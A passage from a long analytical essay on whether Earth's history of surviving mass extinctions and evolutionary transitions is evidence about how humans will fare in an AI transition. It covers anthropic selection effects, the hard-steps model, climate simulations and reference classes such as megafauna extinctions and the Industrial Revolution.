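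Self-indication gives the same answer whichever of these pools we use, which is a point in its favour. The best-known objection to it is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. In this thought experiment, two theories of the universe fit every experiment equally well, but one implies a trillion times more people. Under self-indication, a philosopher could declare that theory a trillion times more likely without measuring anything.

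In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether evolution produces intelligence easily or only by extraordinary luck, on perhaps one living planet in 10^1000. They raise the related worry that self-indication favours the first answer on "almost a priori grounds", meaning almost regardless of what the fossils show. An optimist can use self-indication to answer Bostrom, but most of the resulting confidence comes from counting possible observers, and very little from events on Earth.

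The choice between the rules remains open. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication has to accept the doomsday argument. Thomas disagrees, and in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) he tries to counter the doomsday argument with the principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether intelligence evolves easily, and conclude that the selection objection to this question can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on how such disputes turn out. This verdict is milder than Bostrom's in 2004, but a universe where intelligence evolves easily could still be harsh for incumbents.

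### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie devised the most famous objection to arguments like Bostrom's. In it, a prisoner faces a firing squad, all the marksmen fire, and he survives. He could not have observed any other outcome, but it would be strange for him to conclude that his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to miss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains how this objection bears on Elliott Sober's use of the filter to assess whether life-friendly laws of physics are evidence of a designer. Sober treated "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right" as background knowledge, which gives life-friendly laws a probability of 1 with or without a designer. Assuming our existence in the same way changes the ratio of 59,049 to 1 into 1 to 1.

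Jonathan Weisberg replied that only the second half of Sober's statement describes the filter. "If we exist, the constants must be right" doesn't assume that anyone exists, so the fact that the constants are right can still count as evidence. Matthew Kotzen reached a similar result by treating information about how the observation came about as evidence instead of background. Either reply restores the naive ratio when applied to a single planet. But anyone who treats their own existence as evidence has to say how likely it was beforehand. Bradley Monton points out that this means taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know that they exist.

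The forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a decision to test whether survival is evidence about risk. You play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had, you wouldn't mind switching guns for the second round. But a player who always sticks with the first gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about one chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees a turn with the gun that almost always fires.

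A defender of Bostrom can answer that the prisoner and the roulette player were both alive before the shots, so each could have been among the dead, whereas if life on Earth had failed early, people would never have existed. A better comparison might be a newspaper that interviews survivors of firing squads. If enough prisoners face execution, the newspaper will always find somebody to interview, so its readers learn nothing from the interview about how squads usually aim, although the prisoner learns a great deal from surviving. It is unclear whether people on Earth are more like the prisoner or the reader, because nobody picked out Earth before its history began.

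### What Bostrom's conclusion needs

For the record to give no support at all to the kind hypothesis, all of these have to be true:

1. If any of the upheavals had gone badly, Earth would have had no observers.
2. There are so many living planets that observers would exist somewhere on either hypothesis, or else people should reason as if their own existence were guaranteed.
3. A hypothesis isn't more likely just because it implies more observers.
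4. The pool contains only observers who have come through the same number of upheavals as we have.
5. "Kind" and "harsh" are rival accounts of planets everywhere, as opposed to two types of planet in the same universe.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that half of the million planets are kind and half are harsh. About 295,000 of the kind planets and five of the harsh ones produce observers. Almost every observer therefore lives on a kind planet and should be confident of it, even though the filter still applies. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which people can move to a second planet that they know has a different rate of catastrophes. If they ignore their own planet's good record, they might move to the more dangerous one.

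The second condition may well hold, since our galaxy has billions of rocky planets, although nobody knows how many have life. The fourth condition is more natural than it looks for the past, because nobody able to ask the question lived between the earlier upheavals, but it still has to leave out everyone in the future. Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that such arguments are more rigorous when they place fewer restrictions on the choice of pool. His 2004 conclusion is fragile by that standard, since a different pool can greatly raise or lower the ratio.

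Neither "no support at all" nor the figure of 59,049 to 1 can be treated as established. An undecided person who gave equal weight to the naive and the filtered calculations would put the chance of surviving a sixth upheaval at 70%. That gives some support for optimism, but much less than five survivals in a row might suggest.

### The anthropic shadow

The filter might also distort estimates of how often disasters happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to find the crater. The anthropic shadow is their name for the range of disasters too severe and too recent for observers to have emerged since.

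Their simplest model has two quantities. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humans survive if it does. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Dividing the true chance *P* by this share gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

*η* = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

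Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. If *P* is 0.5 per million years and *Q* is 0.1, only one surviving history in 11 contains an eruption. They conclude that the true chance is 5.5 times what people would estimate from the record (*η* = 5.5). As *Q* approaches zero, *η* grows without limit. They therefore reject an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck Earth and the Moon at higher energies than colliders reach for 4.5 billion years. If one of those collisions could have destroyed everything, survivors would find a harmless record however great the danger was.

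The 5.5 correctly describes what survivors see on average, but Thomas argues that survivors shouldn't use it to correct their beliefs. For example, people might look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. The two possible true rates to compare are one eruption in every two periods and one in 11, with *Q* still at 0.1.

- Among histories that survive all 11 periods, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely at the high rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
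- Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times more likely at the low rate.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1.

The last figure matches what you get by counting eruptions and ignoring the danger of extinction. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency needs no correction. Thomas describes the mistake as base-rate neglect. It's like interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

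He also tells a story about a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it never does. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin, because the chance of silence depends on the number of heads, which he already knows. In the same way, once we have counted the eruptions, we learn nothing more about how often they occur from the fact that none was fatal.

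Ćirković and colleagues include a second model in the same paper, and its formula actually supports Thomas. There are *N* occasions on which a disaster could strike. Each disaster has a chance *α* of happening and a chance *β* of being lethal. The probability that observers exist and find *k* disasters in their past is

*C*(*N*, *k*) *α*^*k* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *k*) (1 − *β*)^*k*

where *C*(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* occasions out of *N*. The only part with *β* in it doesn't contain *α*, so how deadly the disasters are makes no difference to the estimate of how often they happen. If every value of *α* was equally likely at the start, the most likely value is *k*/*N*, which is simply the observed frequency.

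The remaining disagreement is about whether survivors may count the 281. To argue that they may, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars with no risk of extinction. Jill can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence, because she would have been alive to observe the outcome even if Earth had not survived. Jack knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what they believe about volcanoes.

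*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same result using the example of a planet where a catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Inhabitants who still see a blue sky will have found fewer catastrophes than average, but they should not raise their estimate of how often catastrophes happen, because a blue sky is also evidence that they are rare. One reader objected that the comparison works only if nobody can live under a green sky, since people can never find themselves on a planet where life ended, but later withdrew the argument.

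Thomas applies the same criticism to two other studies. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival to estimate the natural risk of extinction. On a simple calculation, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. They worried that a species might need a long time before its members could study their own past, in which case anyone able to study it would find a long record, whatever the risk. Thomas answers that reaching that stage is itself evidence of low risk, and that including this evidence restores the simple estimate.

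Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to get around the filter by using the date of Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would find themselves on a planet that formed early, before a disaster could prevent it. Earth formed rather late, so they inferred that the typical waiting time for such a disaster is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler calculation gives at least 4.5 billion. Both estimates are reassuring, so the philosophical dispute hardly matters in this case.

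These are all estimates of how often disasters strike, but the argument from deep history depends on how often life survives them. Jill's view of Earth helps with that too. If she had been watching Earth from the start and saw life survive five upheavals, she could fairly conclude that life is tough. If she had searched a million planets and reported on one with survivors, drawing the same conclusion would repeat the mistake of the man with the centenarians. Thomas's argument is persuasive for risks on a planet that we can treat as chosen in advance, but less conclusive about life in general if there are a great many planets.

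### Evidence that gets around the filter

Better evidence comes from facts that could easily have been different without preventing anyone from observing them, such as the fate of lineages that are not our ancestors. People could not exist if their own ancestors had died out, but they could exist whether or not trilobites, ammonites or armoured fish survived. Of the Karoo's 41 therapsid genera, at most one can have been in our direct line, so the need for an ancestor can explain at most one of the three known survivors. The other genera are a fairer sample, and they suffered severe losses.

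The filter therefore hides much less about incumbents than about life as a whole. It requires that something survived each upheaval, but not that the dominant animals did. Humans are now the incumbents, so this makes the record more useful for judging the danger AI poses to them.

Even so, the filter still applies to these lineages to some extent. People depend on plants and many other organisms that are not their ancestors, and some extinctions may have been necessary for people to evolve. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković argues that humans would not have evolved if the impact at the end of the Cretaceous had been either smaller or larger. If so, observers like us were bound to find an extinction that removed the dinosaurs and spared some mammals, which means the filter would have selected the best example of creative destruction.

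Comparing separate lineages can also show whether a success was a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom point to convergent evolution, in which different groups evolve similar abilities independently. Octopuses and crows both solve problems well, and neither is an ancestor of humans. If clever behaviour needed extraordinary luck, we would not expect to find it several times on one planet. But octopuses, crows and people all inherited complex cells and some kind of nerve cell from common ancestors. Their intelligence is evidence about the steps that came after those ancestors, but it is little evidence of how often life gets that far. Shulman and Bostrom find that, unless self-indication is right, the evidence rules out many particular ways intelligence might be hard to evolve, but it could still be exceedingly hard.

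The Moon's craters would exist even if an impact had sterilised Earth, so they can help correct the bias in estimates of how often asteroids strike. Ćirković and colleagues accepted in 2010 that comparisons with other bodies could reduce this bias, but thought that dating enough lunar craters was beyond the methods of the time. They also noted that most of the large craters come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Sara Mazrouei and colleagues (2019) have since estimated the ages of 111 younger craters from how far the rocks around them have broken down. They found that impacts became two to three times more frequent about 290 million years ago, and that the ages of Earth's craters show a similar pattern. Astronomers can also count asteroids with telescopes, and estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. These methods give a less biased estimate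 of how often such upheavals begin, but they don't show how life fares afterwards, because there is no life on the Moon to observe.

The best clue to how upheavals end may be the margin by which life survived them. Suppose a planet has 1,000 lineages, each with the same small, independent chance of surviving an upheaval, and the chance that at least one survives is 10%. Among planets where anything survived, about 95% would have just one lineage left. On Earth, by Stanley's estimate, about a fifth of marine species survived even the end-Permian extinction. Observers can only find themselves where life survived, but that doesn't explain so wide a margin, because they could also have found a much narrower escape. The margin is therefore evidence against the harsh hypothesis.

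A record without narrow escapes is evidence of safety only if upheavals do graded damage. If a danger either kills everything or does moderate harm, survivors will see only moderate harm, however likely extinction was. Asteroids come in all sizes, so a planet often hit by sterilising ones should also show signs of many impacts that nearly sterilised it. A new kind of danger to a single species might come without earlier narrow escapes.

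*Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) fits a curve to the share of marine animal genera lost in each time interval, and uses it to estimate that life had about a 15% chance of surviving random extinctions from its origin until today. Spread evenly over some four billion years, that is about a 95% chance of surviving each 100 million years. These figures suggest that Earth was lucky, but not that life is extremely fragile.

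The estimate depends on several weak assumptions. It uses marine animals to represent all life, but microbes can survive conditions that would kill every animal, so the danger to life as a whole may be much lower. The estimate could also be too low, because the model leaves out the heavy asteroid bombardment of about 3.9 billion years ago, which may have destroyed almost everything then alive. Extinction rates have fallen over the last 540 million years, so a single curve may not fit the whole period. Because no extinction in the data was total, the estimated chance of a total one comes entirely from extending the curve beyond what geologists have observed.

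## Models of planets that did and did not make it

Earth's record doesn't include planets that failed to produce observers, so researchers model them. They write rules for how life or climate changes, apply the rules to many imaginary planets, and compare those that end up with observers to those that don't. Such a model can show what a successful planet's history would look like to its inhabitants if success were rare. But its failures are only as realistic as its rules, so researchers can't use it to work out how many real planets failed.

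### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter started this line of work in 1983 by pointing out a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and Carter thought the Sun would keep the planet habitable for about 10 billion years. These times differ by only a factor of about two, although the ageing of stars has no obvious connection to the speed of evolution.

If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts. Carter preferred to think that it usually takes far longer than any star lasts. Most planets would then lose their star before intelligence evolved, and on the few exceptions, observers would necessarily appear before the star died, probably late in its life.

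Carter proposed that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, which are so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the time for which a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time *T*, and observers appear only after *n* hard steps in a fixed order. On the planets that complete all the steps, the average date of step *k* is

*kT* / (*n* + 1)

The proof needs little mathematics. A hard step has the same tiny chance of happening in any million years, so if it happens at all, every date is about equally likely. With several steps, every set of dates in the right order is about equally likely, as if *n* points were marked at random on a line of length *T* and numbered from left to right. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of *T* / (*n* + 1). Step *k* comes at the end of the first *k* gaps, so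 its average date is *kT* / (*n* + 1). Fewer planets succeed when the steps are harder, but the dates on the successful planets hardly change.

If a planet has five billion years to complete four hard steps, the average dates of the steps on planets that succeed are about one, two, three and four billion years. If each step has an expected wait of 50 billion years, about one planet in 260,000 completes all four in time. If the expected wait is 5,000 billion years, only about one in 24 trillion does. Observers on the successful planets would find almost the same average dates in both cases, although the dates on individual planets would vary widely.

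Earth's history roughly fits this pattern. Watson (2025) explains in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that later studies lowered the estimate of Earth's habitable lifetime to five or six billion years. That raises the likely number of hard steps from Carter's estimate of one or two to between three and six.

An evenly spaced series of advances doesn't show that a dependable process produced them, because observers on an extraordinarily lucky planet would find the same pattern. The early appearance of life is equally ambiguous. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats Carter's point that if later steps take very long, observers can exist only where the early ones happened quickly, which makes life's early date "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

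### What the dates imply

Carter's formula assumes that the steps were hard. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to test this assumption using the dates when the steps occurred. In the fullest version of their model, the steps were the origin of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. They used Bayes' rule to estimate how long each step would take on average.

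A Bayesian calculation starts from a set of probabilities called a prior. Their prior gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for the waiting time, between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years. To allow for the observation selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

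Before taking the dates into account, they gave an 18% probability to rates at which a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Afterwards, they gave those rates a probability of 0.03%. They gave 89% to rates so slow that fewer than one such planet in 10^24, roughly the number of stars in the observable universe, would produce intelligence.

The dates are much stronger evidence against fast steps than against slow ones. A step that took a billion years on Earth is unlikely to take only 100 million on average. But we can't use the dates to tell an average of a trillion years from one a million times longer, because successful planets would look the same in both cases. The most extreme results therefore depend on the prior rather than on fossils.

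Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculated how much the prior would have to change. If no step could take more than about 16 billion years on average, there would be a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one in ten chance of producing intelligence. They consider that limit unreasonably low. They may be right, but nobody knows enough about how complex cells or language began to set a limit with confidence.

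They also tested a version in which land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen levels were high, and intelligence couldn't evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast steps more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still went to rates at which intelligence had less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving. The self-indication assumption reverses the result, because it gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that life wasn't extremely unlikely to begin. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so simply becoming multicellular can't have been a hard step.

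So the dates don't prove that intelligence is rare, but they offer no support for the idea that Earth's success was typical.

### How catastrophes can seem to help

In Carter's model, life never loses a step once it has completed it. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added catastrophes that undo earlier steps and dead ends that block later ones. Their model is a Markov chain in which each planet's state records how many steps it has completed, and the planet has a fixed chance per unit of time of moving to another state. They mostly gave each step an expected wait of 1,000 times the planet's habitable lifetime, then calculated when the steps happened in the rare histories that completed them all.

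In one version with six hard steps, a catastrophe could send life back to the beginning during its vulnerable early stages. With an average of five catastrophes per habitable lifetime, the early steps came only slightly sooner than in Carter's model. With an average of 100, the early steps came almost together, and the later steps were spread evenly over the remaining time. Observers on such a planet would probably think it had needed only four hard steps.

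In another version, more complex life was more vulnerable, and the catastrophe rate tripled at each of the last stages. The gaps between steps then shrank towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this could explain why animals, land plants, land vertebrates, large brains and language all appeared in roughly the last 15% of life's history. If so, more of those changes may have been hard steps than Carter's even spacing allows.

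Dead ends have a similar effect. For example, an early form of life might have evolved a genetic code that worked but limited how complex its descendants could become. In successful histories, the better code has to appear before life gets stuck with the worse one, so it appears early.

A simpler example shows how this can make catastrophes look helpful. Suppose a planet is habitable for five billion years, and life there must complete two hard steps, each with an expected wait of 5,000 billion years. Any catastrophe between the steps sends life back to the start, but life is safe after the second step.

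| | No catastrophes | One catastrophe every 50 million years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing both steps | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Average gap between the steps, where both happen | 1.7 billion years | 50 million years |

Catastrophes make success about 50 times less likely, but they also make the successful planets look more than 30 times faster. They do this by eliminating nearly all the histories in which the second step would have come late, not by making that step easier. Anyone who surveyed only inhabited planets would find the fastest progress where catastrophes were most common, and might conclude that catastrophes cause progress.

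Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall state clearly that the acceleration comes from the risk of a catastrophe, not from one happening. Readers could easily miss this in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Historical catastrophes may have accelerated major evolutionary changes*. In it, Bonsall describes evolution as a race against "the possibility of being undone by a catastrophe". He concludes that life is probably rare and that people should take better care of their planet.

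A catastrophe can improve a planet's chances if it frees life from a dead end without undoing any completed steps. With rates from one version of the model, in which only the first of four steps competes with a dead end, such catastrophes make a planet about three times as likely to complete all four. The end-Cretaceous extinction may have been an example of this creative destruction, if the dinosaurs were keeping mammals small. But even a catastrophe that helps in this way can kill the species that were dominant before it.

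The model also can't show whether surviving a catastrophe makes the next step easier, because it gives each step a constant chance. Watson discusses a way this might happen. The severe ice ages before the rise of animals may have confined life to small, isolated refuges, where cooperative groups of cells could develop without invasion by cheats. He adds that such upheavals could promote complexity only if some complex organisms survived.

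Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also considered whether catastrophes alone could explain why intelligence appeared so late. Some astronomers have suggested that gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions in space, held back complex life across the galaxy until they became less common. In a version of the model with five easy steps, a planet without catastrophes had a 97% chance of producing intelligence. Adding a high but falling catastrophe rate delayed the vulnerable steps. But gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, and complex cells took more than a billion years to evolve in the sea. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall therefore think hard steps are the better explanation.

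### 100,000 simulated climates

All of these models assume that a planet stays habitable for billions of years, but that may also take luck. The Sun has grown steadily brighter, and an imbalance in the carbon cycle could freeze the oceans within a few million years. Earth scientists mostly credit feedbacks that counteract warming or cooling with keeping the climate stable. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) tested how much of a planet's success in staying habitable these feedbacks could explain.

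He generated 100,000 planets and gave each one random feedbacks, some stabilising and some destabilising. Each planet also had a long-term push towards warming or cooling, such as a brightening star might cause. The model tracks only surface temperature *T*, which changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

Here *f*(*T*) is the combined effect of the feedbacks at temperature *T*, *φ* sets the strength of the long-term push, and *t* is the time since life began. Random shocks, representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions, also changed the temperature. A planet succeeded if its temperature stayed between −10 and 60 °C for three billion years.

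Tyrrell ran each planet 100 times, changing only the starting temperature and the shocks. About 1.45% of the ten million runs succeeded. If luck alone or feedbacks alone had decided the outcome, the same number of successes would have been distributed very differently:

| | Planets that succeeded at least once | Planets that succeeded all 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if only luck mattered | About 77,000 | 0 |
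| Expected if only feedbacks mattered | About 1,450 | About 1,450 |
| Simulation | 8,710 | 1 |

Nearly all of the successful planets therefore needed both luck and good feedbacks. In separate tests, a planet with no feedbacks failed all 1,000 of its runs, while one that Tyrrell designed to have ideal feedbacks survived all 1,000.

A planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39% chance of succeeding on a second, about 27 times the chance for a planet picked at random. The first success was therefore strong evidence of good feedbacks, but most of these planets still failed the second run. If Earth resembles them, its long habitability is evidence of good climate feedbacks but doesn't show that the outcome was safe.

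The 39% shouldn't be applied directly to Earth, because nobody knows how strong feedbacks are on a typical planet and the model tracks only temperature. Tyrrell tried 37 other sets of assumptions. The success rates varied greatly, but both luck and feedbacks mattered in every set. Noah Planavsky of Yale told Eos the study was "incredibly important".

The temperature limits are also meant for complex life, and some microbes could survive outside them. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* estimates that the chance of an event in space killing the hardiest species on an Earth-like planet is less than one in ten million per billion years. That figure doesn't indicate the risk to humans, who are far less hardy.

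### The case against hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough challenge to Carter in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that these are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. But they argue that there may be no hard steps.

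Each of these steps seems to have happened only once, so researchers usually think they were improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that a step happened several times but only one of the resulting lineages survived. Chloroplasts, for example, descend from a bacterium that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* independently acquired a similar bacterium about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years earlier and died out, biologists would probably never have known about it.

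The other explanation is that the first lineage to take a step prevented others from following. It might have used up the available resources or changed the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because Earth's environment couldn't have supported them earlier. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and fire needs about 88%. The air has reliably contained that much for only roughly the last 400 million years, about 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells need far less oxygen, but even they probably couldn't have evolved before the first lasting rise in oxygen, more than two billion years ago.

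They don't claim to have disproved hard steps. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely, and a planet with a different size or chemistry might never build up oxygen. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, a 2026 review, suggests that the chance of an Earth-like biosphere may be only one in 100 million because of such planetary conditions.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that any one of the steps might have had to wait for the right environment. But he thinks Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between steps are similar to each other and to the billion years or so that Earth has left. Without hard steps, he argues, this would be a remarkable coincidence.

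He also asks why nobody has found signs of other civilisations. If intelligence evolves easily, something else must usually prevent civilisations from spreading visibly through space, and it probably lies in our future. An optimist who uses the 2025 paper to make the past look dependable may therefore have to accept a worse outlook. Mills and colleagues respond to the general puzzle by noting that astronomers have searched for only a tiny fraction of the possible signals. The lack of signs also isn't evidence about AI in particular, because a civilisation's AI successor might spread through space too.

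Watson combines the two views. He accepts that the environment caused long delays, including about half a billion years between the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and large animals. But he thinks these delays followed rare biological events. In a rough calculation, subtracting 1.5 billion years of delays from a five-billion-year window leaves 3.5 billion for hard steps. With two or three steps, Carter's formula predicts that about one billion years will remain at the end, which is what Earth has. Watson's own model also gives two or three steps.

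In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues defend a different pair of hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in living cells the code also contains the instructions for building the interpreter. The code and its interpreter had to arise together and remain stable, which they argue was possible only along a narrow path. They present this as a conjecture, but it shows that the five popular candidates don't exhaust the possibilities, since neither the genetic code nor language is listed separately among them.

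Telescope observations may eventually settle part of the dispute. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson thinks astronomers probably won't find any.

### Likely outcomes and good outcomes

If there were hard steps, premise 4 of the argument from deep history, that upheavals tend to turn out well, loses much of its support. Earth's major transitions would be a series of rare successes, and most planets that started out the same way would have stopped at microbes or earlier. The past would then provide little evidence about the AI transition's chances. It wouldn't show that the transition will fail, since AI doesn't have to wait billions of years for a rare evolutionary accident.

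If Mills and colleagues are right, the ratchet version of the argument is stronger. Complexity would tend to rise on suitable planets, and Smart's belief that similar transitions happen elsewhere would be reasonable.

But even if the rise of intelligence was inevitable, it need not be benign. A likely step could look unique because every other lineage that took it went extinct. Mills and colleagues suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that *Homo sapiens* may have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. If so, the arrival of a highly intelligent species was both predictable and disastrous for its closest competitors. Predictability doesn't guarantee a good outcome for humans either, since in the same account the period in which Earth can support people has a predictable end as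 well as a predictable beginning.

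## Which past events should AI be compared with

Premise 5 of the argument from deep history is that advanced AI is an upheaval of the same kind as the earlier ones. If it isn't, even a perfect record of benign upheavals would be little evidence about AI. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. AI fits into many reference classes, and they lead to very different forecasts.

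### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using invented figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. His doctor would estimate his chance of benefiting from a move there at 10% based on his nationality and 90% based on his disease, and both sets of figures could be correct.

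In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). Many people still follow this advice. For Smith, that class would be English people with tuberculosis. If nobody has figures for them, Reichenbach thought that no conclusion follows from the conflicting figures for the two broader classes. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable conclusion is often still possible.

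Philosophers usually see this as a problem for the theory that defines probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory informative enough to guide decisions. He suggests that all probabilities are conditional. For example, Smith has one chance given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith's doctor which probability to act on.

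Like John Smith, AI belongs to several reference classes. It is a technology, it may become a competitor, and some biologists think it could be a major transition. No past event was all of these at once, so the narrowest class contains only AI, and we have no statistics for it. Anyone who wants a forecast has to argue that some similarities matter more than others.

### Species that met a more capable competitor

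Optimists tend to cite mass extinctions and major transitions. Pessimists more often cite what happened to other species when they met *Homo sapiens*.

About 100,000 years ago, at least four other kinds of human existed: the Neanderthals of western Eurasia, the Denisovans of Asia, and two small-bodied species on islands in Southeast Asia, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. Their only known trace from the last 30,000 years is DNA. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2% of their genomes from Neanderthals, and some populations in Oceania and the Philippines also have Denisovan ancestry.

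A reader's comment on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* overstates the case when it blames our species for the loss of every other large-brained, two-legged ape and expects humans to suffer the same fate if AI becomes a serious ecological competitor. The comment names *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis*, but all three disappeared at least hundreds of thousands of years before *Homo sapiens* existed. Neanderthals overlapped with modern humans, but they lived in small, inbred groups in an unstable climate, and researchers disagree about how much competition contributed to their extinction. There is no direct evidence that modern humans ever met the two island species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*.

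The losses among large mammals are better documented. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues (2024) count at least 161 mammal species that died out in the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed more than a tonne, 11 are left. Juraj Bergman and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found declines in 91% of them. The timing fits the spread of humans better than it fits changes in climate. Climate probably still contributed in some regions, especially northern Eurasia.

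Africa lost roughly a fifth of its genera of large mammals, whereas Australia lost nearly nine-tenths. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and developed defences. *Paleontological study of extinctions* cites this, and the partnership between people and dogs, as grounds for hope. But the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and a transition to AI within a few decades would be more like the arrival of humans in Australia. Africa's figure may also reflect survivorship bias, because many of its giant plant-eaters had died out in the few million years before the count begins.

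### Farming and industrialisation

In human economic transitions, the incumbents are people who make their living in an established way. Researchers can measure how these people fared instead of guessing from population sizes.

Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of farming on health by comparing people's heights with what their genes predicted. Someone shorter than predicted probably had too little food or too much illness as a child. The researchers used bones and DNA from 167 people who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Relative to their genetic predictions, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter on average than the hunter-gatherers before them. Heights recovered over the next few thousand years, and people in the Iron Age were 3.3 centimetres taller than the early farmers on the same measure. When the researchers also adjusted for differences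 in ancestry, the initial drop shrank to 2.8 centimetres, which could plausibly be due to chance, so the result is only suggestive.

These are the farmers' heights, and the hunter-gatherers may have fared worse. Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2024) found that when farming reached Denmark about 5,900 years ago, newcomers replaced the local population so thoroughly that the hunter-gatherers left little genetic trace. The two groups mixed more in other parts of Europe.

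Britain's Industrial Revolution left written records of wages and prices. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, which are adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before the large gains came.

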